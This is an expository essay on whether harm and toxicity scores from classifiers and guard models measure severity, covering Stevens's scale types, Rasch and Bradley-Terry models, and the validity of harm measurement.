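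The main objection is that these methods need several labels from each rater and a record of who gave each label, which most datasets don't have. They also require someone to decide whose judgement should count, which Bisharat and colleagues list as a drawback. But pooling the labels doesn't avoid that choice, because it weights each group by how many of its members are on the panel, which may only reflect who was available to do the work.

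### What severity consists of

A severity label needs some account of what makes one harm worse than another. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people over ten months. Forty were experts, mostly in content moderation and policy, and twelve were ordinary social media users. Participants sorted cards for 20 categories of harmful content by severity and explained their choices as they went.

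From these explanations, Scheuerman and colleagues identified four types of harm: physical, emotional, relational and financial. They also found eight dimensions that affect a harm's severity: perspectives, intent, agency, experience, scale, urgency, vulnerability and sphere. The framework doesn't combine these dimensions into a score. The participants didn't judge real posts, because the researchers thought it unethical to show them any, so the results are better evidence of how people reason about severity than of how they would grade a given comment.

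Several of these dimensions depend on facts that the text may not contain. The comment about the back door is worse if its author has stalked the woman before, and more urgent if he is standing outside. A classifier or rater given only the comment has access to neither fact. Better grades can't supply the missing information, although a platform might have some of it in its records.

Yin and colleagues use seven dimensions for AI models' responses. Some, such as intention and whether the harm affects an individual or a group, resemble those of Scheuerman and colleagues. Others concern the writing itself, including how graphic it is and whether it discusses, explains or endorses the harm. Graphic content isn't always the most severe. *Objectionable Online Content* (2021), a white paper, describes war films that show the dire consequences of violence as less risky than superhero films that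 make it look justified. Opinions about severity may vary by country, which Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) studied in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*.

### Do likelihood and severity rise together?

Defenders of the usual practice can reply that cases like the insult and the threat are exceptions. Suppose each reader has a personal limit and calls any comment that exceeds it toxic. A more severe comment exceeds more readers' limits, so a larger share of readers call it toxic. A score trained on their yes/no labels would then rank comments by severity, even though nobody had rated severity.

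The argument works if readers agree on what a comment means and differ only in how much they will tolerate. It fails for veiled threats, where readers disagree about the meaning. It also fails once a comment exceeds nearly everyone's tolerance. For example, a vicious insult and a detailed death threat might both score 0.99. The score should therefore track severity fairly well from harmless to harmful content, but poorly among clearly harmful items.

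The strongest support comes from Yadav, who compared toxicity probabilities from an anonymised commercial model with severity scores for 7,599 comments in a hate-speech dataset. A statistical model had derived the severity scores from raters' answers. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.79. That is high enough for the probability to be useful for roughly sorting comments by severity, though many pairs of comments would still be in the wrong order.

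Yin and colleagues tested guard models on 988 harmful responses at four severity levels. The table gives the share of responses each guard flagged as unsafe.

| Guard model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10% | 46% | 77% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 7% | 50% | 86% | 83% |
| ShieldGemma | 15% | 70% | 94% | 94% |
| BingoGuard | 19% | 75% | 95% | 97% |

Detection rises steeply up to level 3 and then levels off, as we would expect from the argument about personal limits. But Yin and colleagues suspect that WildGuard shows this pattern because most of its training examples were at levels 3 and 4.

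They also conclude that the probability of "unsafe" is only weakly correlated with severity. Llama Guard 3's average probability was above 0.9 at every level and did not rise steadily with severity. But these averages must leave out responses that the guard classified as safe. It flagged only 10% of level 1 responses, and the rest presumably had probabilities below 0.5, so the average across all level 1 responses could not be above about 0.55. The weak correlation therefore applies to content that the guard has flagged. This is still a problem for a platform that wants to use scores above its threshold to decide on penalties.

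The test set had more than one response for 279 prompts, so Yin and colleagues could check whether the probabilities ranked those responses by severity. Llama Guard 3's ranking was wrong for 56 prompts (20%) and BingoGuard's for 80 (29%). Both did better than guessing, which would get at least half of the rankings wrong. BingoGuard had trained on severity grades as well as safe/unsafe labels, but this evidently didn't turn its "unsafe" probability into a severity score.

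Other automatic scores vary widely in how well they match human judgement. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025) combined ratings for nine kinds of risk and reports a Spearman correlation of 0.572 with human safety ratings on 936 items. *T-IMPACT* (2026) compared an automatic severity score for manipulated posts with the judgements of three raters and found a correlation of 0.025, or 0.115 after adjustment. Comparing each rater with the others gave 0.428, so human disagreement explains only part of the low correlation. Developers also can't validate one model's severity ratings by comparing them with another's. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) found that the ratings of large language models agreed with each other but not with those of students or experts.

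The difference between sorting and grading matters most when people need different kinds of help. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) compared OpenAI's self-harm scores with a psychiatrist's grades for 516 posts from a suicide forum. The four grades were a mention of suicide with no sign of personal risk, passive thoughts, active planning, and an attempt or immediate danger. The researchers converted the scores into grades using thresholds they chose by hand after looking at the distribution of scores.

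The converted scores separated the two lower grades from the two higher ones with an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for calling every post high-risk, since 65% of the posts belonged to the higher grades. On all four grades, their macro-F1 was only 0.395. Language models that used the psychiatrist's written criteria reached up to 0.562, but they had an advantage because the same psychiatrist wrote the criteria and graded the posts. OpenAI's scores put 69 of the 123 posts about active planning, and 21 of the 54 about passive thoughts, in the top grade with the attempts. A crisis team that used these scores to choose whom to contact first would often be unable to tell people with passive thoughts or active plans from those who had made an attempt.

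## Are the scores ordinal or interval?

Scores form an *interval scale* if equal differences between them represent equal differences in whatever they measure, so that moving from 0.2 to 0.3 adds as much as moving from 0.8 to 0.9. They form an *ordinal scale* if only their order is meaningful. A classifier can rank every comment correctly even if its scores are only ordinal, but averaging them makes sense only if they form an interval scale.

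### Stevens's four scales

The terms "ordinal" and "interval" come from a debate about whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science began debating the question in 1932, using as its test case a loudness scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped build. Its 19 members never agreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how freely one can change the numbers without losing what they represent.

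| Scale | Changes allowed | Example | Statistics that become usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things distinct | Numbers on football shirts | Counts, most common class |
| Ordinal | Any change that preserves order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | A new unit and a new zero (x′ = ax + b, with a positive) | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Mean, standard deviation |
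| Ratio | A new unit only (x′ = ax, with a positive) | Length, weight | Ratios and percentages |

Suppes and Zinnes's *Basic measurement theory* (1963) turned this idea into a test. A numerical statement is *meaningful* if no allowed change of scale affects whether it is true. Suppose yesterday's high was 100°F and today's is 110°F. Today's number is 1.10 times yesterday's, but in Celsius the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15, so "10% hotter" is not meaningful. "January was warmer than February on average" is meaningful, because changing the unit and zero turns each month's mean m into am + b, and the larger mean stays larger.

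### Two forums

Forum A has two comments, which score 0.1 and 0.9. Forum B also has two, and both score 0.45.

| | Forum A | Forum B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.10 and 0.90, mean 0.50 | 0.45 and 0.45, mean 0.45 | A |
| Square roots | 0.32 and 0.95, mean 0.63 | 0.67 and 0.67, mean 0.67 | B |

Taking square roots doesn't change the rank of any comment. If the scores only rank comments, the second row is as valid as the first, and "forum A is more toxic on average" isn't meaningful.

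A threshold still flags the same comments if it is transformed along with the scores. On the original scores, a threshold of 0.5 flags only the comment in forum A that scored 0.9. If the scores are replaced by their square roots, the threshold becomes 0.71 and flags the same comment. A platform that left the threshold at 0.5 would also flag both of forum B's comments.

The temperature setting in some guard models can change which of two forums has the higher average harm score, even when the individual scores stay in the same order. Suppose one forum has scores of 0.02 and 0.80, which average 0.41, and another has two scores of 0.40. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the averages to 0.40 and 0.45, so the second forum now looks worse.

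The sigmoid turns equal steps in the raw value into unequal steps in the score, so it matters which of the two is used. Severity might rise evenly with the score, with the raw value or with neither.

Some comparisons of averages don't depend on the scale. If one forum has at least as large a share of comments above every possible threshold as another, its average will be at least as high after any order-preserving change to the scores. Forums A and B don't meet this condition, because all of B's comments score above 0.3 compared with half of A's, but half of A's score above 0.7 and none of B's do. A researcher can plot these shares for each forum before reporting an average. If the lines cross, which forum has the higher average depends on the scale.

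### Practices that need more than order

Toxicity researchers very often average scores. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) write that a Perspective score has no meaning "in absolute terms", yet they rate each Twitter user by their tweets' average score. To compare the tweets themselves, they use medians and a rank-based test, which depend only on the order of the scores. They also describe a study of more than a million German tweets that averaged scores for five Perspective attributes, including profanity and severe toxicity. That average makes sense only if all five attributes share a unit, so that 0.1 more profanity offsets 0.1 less severe toxicity.

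A percentage change in scores is meaningful only if the scale has equal steps and a true zero. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a well-known set of test prompts and found that average toxicity was 34% lower, at 0.19 instead of 0.29. If the scores only rank prompts, that percentage is meaningless. Their count of prompts scoring above 0.5 is still meaningful in that case, because it doesn't depend on equal steps or a true zero.

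One of their metrics, *expected maximum toxicity*, takes the highest score among 25 continuations that a language model writes for a prompt, then averages these maxima over many prompts. Finding each maximum requires only an ordinal scale, but averaging the maxima requires an interval scale. If two models' maxima matched the scores of forums A and B, taking square roots would reverse the models' ranking. The share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5 avoids this problem, but it treats a maximum of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99.

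Turning grades into numbers raises the same difficulty. Coding low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 makes one low and one high item equal to two mediums. Coding them as 1, 2 and 10 keeps the order but makes the low-high pair far worse. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a 2022 study of how raters' identities affect their labels, codes "very toxic" as −2, "toxic" as −1, "unsure" as 0 and "not toxic" as 1. A comment that one rater labels "toxic" and another "not toxic" therefore averages 0, as if both had been unsure. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) instead summarises each comment's five ratings by their median and maximum, which correspond to the same grades under any coding that keeps the order.

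*FlexGuard* has equal steps between its grades of harm because its developers defined them that way. The rubric for its training scores divides the range from 0 to 100 into five bins of 20 points, one for each grade from benign to extreme. The developers then rescaled the scores to agree with existing labels, fitting safe items into the range from 0 to 40 and unsafe ones into 40 to 100. A score of 50 became 20 if the label was "safe" and 70 if it was "unsafe". These choices don't undermine a threshold, which needs only order, but they give no reason to think that moving from benign to low adds as much harm as moving from high to extreme.

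### The football numbers

The best-known attack on Stevens's rules is a parable by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), a retired professor sells shirt numbers from a vending machine. The freshman team complains that its 1,600 numbers are too low. A statistician finds that all the numbers in the machine average 54.3 with a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's average 50.3. For a random sample of 1,600, that gap is 10 standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation. When the professor protests that football numbers are only names and that nobody can add them, the statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from".

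Many critics of Stevens cite the story because a calculation he forbids leads to the useful conclusion that someone probably tampered with the machine. In *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) point out that this conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The numbers only name the players, but their average also indicates how biased the machine is, and Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue that it does so on an interval scale. The scale type therefore depends on what someone uses the numbers to measure.

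I find this the most useful way to think about harm scores too.

If the scores are calibrated probabilities, their sum is the expected number of harmful comments, which is 1.0 for forum A and 0.9 for forum B. Forum A then has 11% more harmful comments on average. We can no longer replace the scores with their square roots, because those would not match the true frequencies. Even calibrated scores don't measure how severe the harm is.

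Zand Scholten and Borsboom recount other, practical objections. Some critics argue that real data rarely fit Stevens's categories neatly, and others that the statistics he forbids usually agree with those he permits. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and that the error depends on how unequal the steps are. This is a fair defence of averages when two forums differ greatly, but a weaker one when they rank close together, because a modest stretch at one end of the scale can reverse their order.

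### Does the order hold for severity?

Even an ordinal reading of the scores needs evidence if they are taken to measure severity. Perspective's toxicity score estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, so polite, accurate instructions for poisoning someone could score very low. Yet *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the score as quantifying "the severity of harmful content", and suggests that a model with high scores may fail in particularly harmful ways.

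Paired comparisons test order directly. Raters see two comments and pick the worse one, without having to score either on a numerical scale. For a 2022 competition, Jigsaw had expert raters compare pairs drawn from 14,000 comments, and entrants' models had to give the worse comment the higher score. Das, Saha and Das (2022) report in *Which one is more toxic?* that the winning entry agreed with the raters on 81.39% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

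The competition came without training data, so Das and colleagues made severity scores by adding up weights for existing labels: 12 for severe toxicity, 8 for a threat, 6 for an insult, 5 for obscenity and 4 for toxicity, among others. An obscene, toxic insult scores 15 and a toxic threat only 12, but different weights could reverse that order. One model trained on these sums still agreed with the raters on 80.16% of pairs, so fairly arbitrary weights can preserve a rough order of severity. Das and colleagues also checked the 100 pairs on which their best model disagreed most strongly with the raters. They sided with the model on 68, sided with the raters on 3, and called 29 ties. This suggests that some of the remaining errors came from the raters, although Das and colleagues were judging their own model.

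Paired comparisons can also show whether raters share a consistent order. If 70% find a threat worse than an insult, and 60% find the insult worse than a swear word, then at least 70% should find the threat worse than the swear word. Suppes and Zinnes call this *strong stochastic transitivity*. If it fails badly, raters may be weighing different things in different pairs, and a single severity score can't reproduce all their choices.

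Comparing scores with human grades is a less direct test. Across 1,000 items, scores from the language model that labeled *FlexGuard*'s training data had Spearman correlations with human severity grades of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses. In *Watch Your Language* (2023), ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had Pearson correlations of about 0.60 with the median human rating, but Pearson correlation itself assumes equal steps between ratings.

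The "unsafe" probabilities of ordinary guard models seem to order severity less well. *FlexGuard* tested several guards under a strict policy, which counts everything above benign as unsafe, and a loose one, which counts only the top two of five grades. Each guard had a new threshold for each policy and was scored by F1, which is high only if the guard catches most unsafe items and most of what it flags is unsafe. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 83% under the strict policy to 67% under the loose one.

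The developers treat this fall as evidence of brittleness, but the base rate also fell, from 50% to 25%. Flagging every item would give an F1 of 67% under the strict policy and only 40% under the loose one, so the two results aren't comparable. Comparing guards under the same policy is fairer. Under the loose policy, FlexGuard reached 78% on prompts, Qwen3Guard 67% and WildGuard 59%. On responses, FlexGuard reached 82% and Qwen3Guard 80%. FlexGuard also had the advantage of being trained on severity scores.

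Another check is whether paraphrases get similar scores. If they don't, the order of two comments will depend on their wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found that paraphrasing caused large swings in the safety scores of six open guard models. Additional training reduced the variation by about 58%. Nogara and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching a sentence from active to passive voice significantly changed its Perspective score. Such swings matter most for comments with similar scores, and a guard model could still reliably rank a death threat above a harmless remark.

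### Is severity a quantity at all?

The psychologist Joel Michell thinks Stevens's definition of measurement is too permissive. Stevens defined it as assigning numerals to things according to rules, which any scoring formula does. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) found definitions of this form in 39 of 44 psychology books, and none that resembled the one physicists use. Physicists define measurement as finding the ratio of an amount of an attribute to a unit, which is possible only if amounts of that attribute can be added together.

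Michell argues that the claim that an attribute has such amounts is an empirical hypothesis, which could be false, and that researchers should test it before they build an instrument. By this standard, a provider that returns severity in steps of 0.2 has built an instrument without showing that there is a quantity for it to measure. Defenders of psychological testing reply that researchers can test this hypothesis only together with the other assumptions of a statistical model, and that much of science works this way.

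We can test whether length is a quantity by laying two rods end to end and comparing them with a third. Insults can't be combined this way, but Michell notes that the same is true of temperature and density, which physicists established as quantities by indirect evidence. *Conjoint measurement*, a theory that R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, offers indirect tests that use only information about order.

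Suppose the severity of a threat depends on what it threatens (damage to a car, a beating or a killing) and on how specific it is (vague, with an address, or with an address and a time). Raters put the nine combinations in order. If severity is the sum of a contribution from each factor, their order has to obey certain rules. A killing must be worse than a beating at every level of detail, if it is at one. A less obvious rule, *double cancellation*, works like this:

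1. Raters find a threat to a car with an address worse than a vague threat of a beating. Adding the address therefore outweighs the gap between car damage and a beating.
2. They find a threat of a beating with an address and a time worse than a threat to kill with an address alone. Adding the time therefore outweighs the gap between a beating and a killing.
3. Together, the two details must outweigh the whole gap between car damage and a killing. Raters should therefore find a threat to a car with an address and a time worse than a vague threat to kill.

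If raters consistently make the first two judgements but reject the third, no numbers assigned to the two factors will sum to totals that match the raters' order. If the order passes this test and meets the theory's other conditions, some of them technical, the factors' contributions are fixed except for their common unit and each factor's zero. The contributions are then on an interval scale, even though raters never rated the size of a difference.

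Michell found that few psychologists had run such tests, and most of those who had were studying sensations. The rules are exact but people's judgements are noisy, so a few violations could just be inconsistency. Rasch models, which researchers have applied to hate speech, allow for this noise by predicting the probability of each judgement.

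## Can severity of harm be measured on an interval scale?

The most direct attempt to build an interval scale for harmful content is a hate speech scale from the University of California, Berkeley. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) compares ordinary classifiers to a weather forecast that gives only the chance of a "hot" day. The researchers wanted a scale more like a thermometer, which would show how far apart two comments are.

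### Ten questions about each comment

Kennedy and colleagues first described eight levels of speech about a group, from support and counterspeech (speech that opposes hate) up to calls for genocide. They then replaced the single question "Is this hate speech?" with nine narrower ones. Raters judge, for example, whether a comment is disrespectful, whether it humiliates a group or compares its members to animals, and whether it calls for violence or mass killing. Most questions have five graded answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They added a plain hate speech question as a tenth, for comparison with older methods.

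*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting dataset of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, labeled by 11,143 workers in the United States. Each worker judged 26 comments. Twenty came from the main pool, where each comment went to about four workers. The other six came from a shared reference set, where each comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. This overlap let the researchers compare workers who had no other comments in common.

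### Separating the comment from the rater

The method is a *many-facet Rasch model*, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It predicts the log odds that a rater will choose grade k rather than the grade just below it:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

- θ is the severity of the comment.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. It is high for the genocide question, because few comments are hateful enough to get a high grade on it.
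- α is the strictness of the rater.
- τ_k is a step value, which allows some grades to be harder to reach than others.

Here, a "strict" rater calls fewer comments hateful, just as a strict examiner gives fewer high marks. In content moderation, "strict" usually means the opposite.

All four quantities are in units of log odds, or *logits*. Raising a comment's severity by one logit multiplies the odds of the higher grade by about 2.7. If one rater answers the same question about two comments, subtracting one equation from the other removes δ, α and τ and leaves only the difference in severity. If the model is right, the distance between the comments doesn't depend on who rates them or which question the rater answers. Rasch theorists call this property *invariance*. Kennedy and colleagues rejected more flexible models, in which severity affects the answers to some questions more strongly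 than others, because those models lack invariance.

Suppose two raters consider whether a comment humiliates immigrants, and can answer no (0), unsure (1) or yes (2). The question has a difficulty of 0.6 and step values of −0.5 and 0.5. Ana is strict (α = 1) and answers "no". Ben is lenient (α = −1) and answers "yes". The software looks for the severity that makes this pair of answers most probable, which is 0.6. At that severity, the model gives these probabilities:

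| Rater | θ − δ − α | No | Unsure | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (strict) | −1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Ben (lenient) | 1 | 8% | 35% | 57% |

Both raters gave their most likely answer, so their disagreement is no evidence of carelessness.

Suppose two raters as lenient as Ben see another comment, and one says "no" and the other "yes". The average grade is again 1, but the estimated severity is −0.4, one logit lower than for the first comment, because lenient raters say "yes" more easily. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* suggests that scores above 0.5 are approximately hate speech and that scores from −1 to 0.5 are neutral or ambiguous. The first comment would therefore narrowly count as hate speech, while the second would be neutral or ambiguous. Two answers are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, but a typical comment in the corpus that targets a group has about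 40, because four raters each answer ten questions.

Kennedy and colleagues describe a rater's strictness as a bias to remove, while Sachdeva and colleagues, an overlapping team, describe the same number as the annotator's perspective. Removing strictness is easy to defend if the rater has misread the answer options, but less so if the rater belongs to the group under attack and notices things that others miss. Sachdeva and colleagues also report that raters were more likely to find elements of hate speech in comments about groups they identified with. A single strictness value per rater can't account for this, because it is the same for every target group.

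### How well the answers fit

Researchers check a Rasch model with *mean-square* statistics, which compare how much the answers vary around the model's predictions with how much they would vary if the model were correct. A value of 1 is ideal. Higher values mean the answers are more erratic than expected, and lower values mean they are more predictable. *Outfit* is especially sensitive to very surprising answers, and *infit* to answers about comments close to the question's level. Kennedy and colleagues accepted values from 0.7 to 1.3, and all ten questions passed.

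| Question | Difficulty (logits) | Infit | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −2.62 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Respect | −2.26 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Attack or defend | −1.10 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Insult | −0.94 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Inferior status | −0.51 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| Dehumanize | 0.61 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Humiliate | 0.63 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Violence | 2.22 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
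| Genocide | 3.11 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The difficulties follow roughly the order Kennedy and colleagues had expected, from negative sentiment to genocide. The average score of the reference comments rose with each level of hate speech they had defined in advance, but levels 2 and 3 (hostility and dehumanization) were close together, as were levels 4 and 5 (violence and genocide). The researchers suggest merging each pair.

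The good fit partly reflects decisions the researchers made after seeing the data. They excluded 31.6% of the raters, some for erratic or suspiciously uniform answers and others for reasons such as finishing too quickly. They also merged answer options that raters had not used consistently. Rasch theorists defend this practice by arguing that a misfitting rater or question is a faulty part of the instrument, so the researcher should repair it rather than loosen the model. That is reasonable, but a repaired instrument needs to be tested on new raters, because the repairs were based partly on the old data.

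Kennedy and colleagues then trained neural networks to predict the severity score from the text alone. The best network's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the raters' scale, compared with 0.66 for Perspective's toxicity score and 0.42 for its identity attack score. The comparison favours their networks, which were trained on this scale. It also uses a straight-line conversion of Perspective's scores, which can't correct for probabilities bunching near 0 and 1.

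The paper's most accurate network had a root mean square error of 1.08 logits. That is larger than the 0.61-logit gap between the paper's example of a biased comment (0.90) and its example of dehumanization (1.51). So even if the raters' scale has equal steps, a classifier's estimate for a single comment is too rough to separate neighbouring levels reliably.

### Scales built from choices

Another way to deal with differences in raters' strictness is to ask them only which of two comments is worse. A rater's strictness applies equally to both comments, so it cancels out. Jigsaw chose this method for its severity competition because each person has their own threshold for toxicity, and raters agree much more when one comment is obviously worse. When both comments are harmless, people often choose at random.

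The *Bradley-Terry model* turns such choices into a scale. In the version that *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes, each text i has a positive strength w_i, and the probability that raters place i above j is

P(i above j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

If λ is the logarithm of the strength, the log odds are λ_i − λ_j. Subtracting one comment's equation from another's in the Rasch model leaves the same difference.

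The Bradley-Terry model makes testable predictions. Suppose again that 70% of raters find a threat worse than an insult, and 60% find the insult worse than a swear word. The odds are 2.33 and 1.5. Under the model, these multiply to 3.5, so 78% of raters should find the threat worse than the swear word. Strong stochastic transitivity requires only that the share be at least 70%, so a result of 95% would satisfy that rule but count against Bradley-Terry.

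Jigsaw's competition judged entrants only on whether they put each pair of comments in the same order as the raters. Doing well in it is therefore evidence about order, but not about whether equal steps in a model's scores match equal steps in severity.

*Best-worst scaling* gets more information from each judgement. A rater sees four comments and picks the most and the least offensive, which settles five of the six possible pairs. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) used this method to score 6,000 Reddit comments with 725 raters. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six raters judged each set, giving 48 judgements per comment. A comment's score is the share of those judgements in which raters picked it as most offensive minus the share in which they picked it as least offensive. A comment picked 30 times as most offensive and twice as least offensive would score 28/48,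 or 0.58.

These scores are repeatable. Hada and colleagues split the judgements in half at random 100 times, computed scores from each half, and found an average correlation of 0.88 between the two sets. Predictions from a classifier called HateBERT correlated with the scores at 0.886.

Even if scores are repeatable, equal differences in score may not mean equal differences in severity, and they probably don't when the scores come from counting raters' choices. If all raters agree perfectly on the order, a comment worse than a share u of the dataset will be the worst in a random set of four with probability u³ and the mildest with probability (1 − u)³. Its expected score is u³ − (1 − u)³, which is 0.41 for a comment worse than 75% of the others and 0.73 for one worse than 90%. The score then depends only on rank, so adding a thousand vicious comments to the dataset would lower the score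 of every milder comment, even though its text hadn't changed.

Real raters disagree, and how often they disagree gives some information about how far apart two comments are in severity. But Ruddit's scores still depend on which comments are in the dataset. Reddit's moderators had already removed the worst material, and only 25 comments fall in the top tenth of the range. A score of 0.9 therefore means that a comment is very offensive compared with the others that moderators left up.

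### What test makers would want to know

People who design educational and psychological tests don't accept a good model fit as proof that a test measures what its name suggests. They also look for evidence about its content, its internal structure, its reliability, its relation to other measures and the consequences of using it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this approach to computer systems. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which uses their framework to study search rankings, lists seven kinds of validity:

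- *Face validity*: the measure looks plausible.
- *Content validity*: it rests on a coherent understanding of the concept and, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds, covers every relevant aspect.
- *Convergent validity*: it agrees with other measures of the same thing.
- *Discriminant validity*: it doesn't pick up something else as well.
- *Predictive validity*: it predicts related facts that someone can observe.
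- *Hypothesis validity*: it supports what researchers already know about the concept.
- *Consequential validity*: the effects of using it are acceptable.

Jacobs and Wallach treat reliability separately, as the stability of scores when someone repeats the measurement.

The Berkeley scale has strong evidence of content validity, but the concept it measures is narrow. Its questions are about groups, and a rater who finds no targeted group skips most of them. A man's threat to kill his former wife could therefore go almost unmeasured.

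Kennedy and colleagues report a high reliability of 0.94 for the comment scores, where 1 would mean no random error. But the model treats a rater's ten answers as separate pieces of evidence, even though they overlap. For example, anyone who calls for genocide is also calling for violence. This overlap makes the scores look more precise than they are. Kennedy and colleagues say that a model designed for bundles of related ratings would give a more accurate figure.

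Kennedy and colleagues compared each comment's severity with the share of its raters who called it hate speech, a comparison that bears on the difference between likelihood and severity. The correlation was 0.60, so agreement among raters explained only 36% of the variation in severity. They conclude that agreement is a poor substitute for a severity scale. Small panels must account for part of the mismatch, however, because with four raters the share who say "yes" can take only five values. A hundred raters per comment might bring the two measures closer together.

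Evidence about consequences is the thinnest. Kennedy and colleagues leave studies of policy changes and moderation tools to future work. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) suggests why this matters. In its interviews, 12 practitioners who evaluate AI systems discussed tools for detecting content that demeans social groups or leaves them out. The paper also cites 2025 work by Wallach, one of its co-authors, and colleagues on how the meaning of such concepts can vary with use, language and culture.

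Every practitioner had rejected at least one published tool. Some found that a tool's makers had never clearly defined the concept they wanted to measure, and others found that the test items didn't match it. Even a tool they trusted could give them a score they had no way to judge. One asked, "when will this number become problematic?" Putting the scores on an interval scale wouldn't settle that. Celsius has equal steps, but doctors still needed evidence about illness to decide which body temperature counts as a fever.

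### Is harm one dimension?

A single severity score assumes that comments differ along one dimension, so a more severe comment should get higher grades on every question. Kennedy and colleagues found that grades on all the questions correlate positively, with *polychoric correlations* from 0.31 to 0.93. This measure allows for raters rarely choosing the top grades on some questions. Violence and genocide were the most closely correlated pair, followed by insult and respect.

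Sachdeva and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary rank correlations. Violence and genocide were strongly related to each other but only weakly to the rest. They see this as support for a single spectrum, because neighbouring questions should agree most. That reading is fair for rank correlations, which fall when one question is much harder than another. Polychoric correlations are supposed to correct for differences in difficulty, so they should be roughly equal for all pairs if every question measures a single dimension of severity equally well. Their wide range suggests that contempt for a group and incitement against it are partly separate.

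The distinction matters because of how the Rasch model adds up answers. When the same raters judge two comments, only each comment's total number of points affects its severity, and a point on the genocide question counts the same as any other. After Sachdeva and colleagues merged the answer options, sentiment and respect run from 0 to 4, insult and attack from 0 to 3 and humiliation from 0 to 2, while the other five questions are worth one point each. The maximum is 21. Here is how the model might score two comments:

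| Questions | Furious rant | Cold call for extermination |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and respect | 8 | 6 |
| Insult and attack | 6 | 5 |
| Humiliation | 2 | 1 |
| Inferior status and hate speech | 2 | 2 |
| Dehumanization, violence and genocide | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 17 |

The rant gets the higher severity score. A fit statistic might flag the second comment's answers as unusual, but that wouldn't change its score. A platform that cares most about incitement should therefore look at the answers to the violence and genocide questions as well as the total.

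*Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, raises a similar question about who suffers the harm. About 79% of annotators scored harm to others higher on average than harm to themselves, and about 11% did the reverse. A constant gap would be compatible with one dimension, since people may say "yes" more readily to one question than to the other. A reversal is harder to explain that way, but only two annotators reversed by more than half a point, so this is weak evidence for two dimensions.

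### Are the steps equal?

Good model fit doesn't show that equal differences in the score represent equal amounts of harm. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, has two equivalent forms. Suppose three comments have evenly spaced λ values of 0, 1 and 2. Their strengths, w, are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second gap is nearly three times the first. Both sets of numbers predict the same choices, so no amount of data on choices could show which set measures severity. The Rasch model can also be rewritten this way, with multiplication in place of addition.

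A defender can answer that physical measurement involves the same kind of choice. Physicists could replace every length with its exponential and rewrite their laws to match, but they prefer the scale on which lengths add. Logits are likewise a sensible choice because they let severity, difficulty and strictness combine by addition. This justifies calling the scale interval in the limited sense that equal steps have equal effects on the log odds of raters' answers. Equal steps don't necessarily correspond to equal differences in damage to the people the comments target.

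The logit is also a strange unit because its size depends on how inconsistent raters are. If nearly everyone agrees that adding a swear word makes an insult slightly worse, the votes on that pair alone would suggest a large gap. If raters split evenly over whether a death threat is worse than publishing someone's address, the estimated gap is zero, even if each rater thinks the difference is enormous. Comparisons with other comments can reveal the first problem. If raters judge each of the two insults worse than other comments about equally often, the model will place the insults close together and fail to predict the lopsided vote between them. The second problem can remain even when the model fits well.

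*VetScore* (2026), which evaluates long answers to veterinary questions, fitted a Rasch-family model to annotators' ratings of how much harm each claim could do. The annotators differed substantially in where they moved from one grade to the next, but their fit values were within the 0.7 to 1.3 band. These values suggest that each annotator applied a consistent standard, which is useful for combining their ratings, but they do not test whether the steps in harm are equal.

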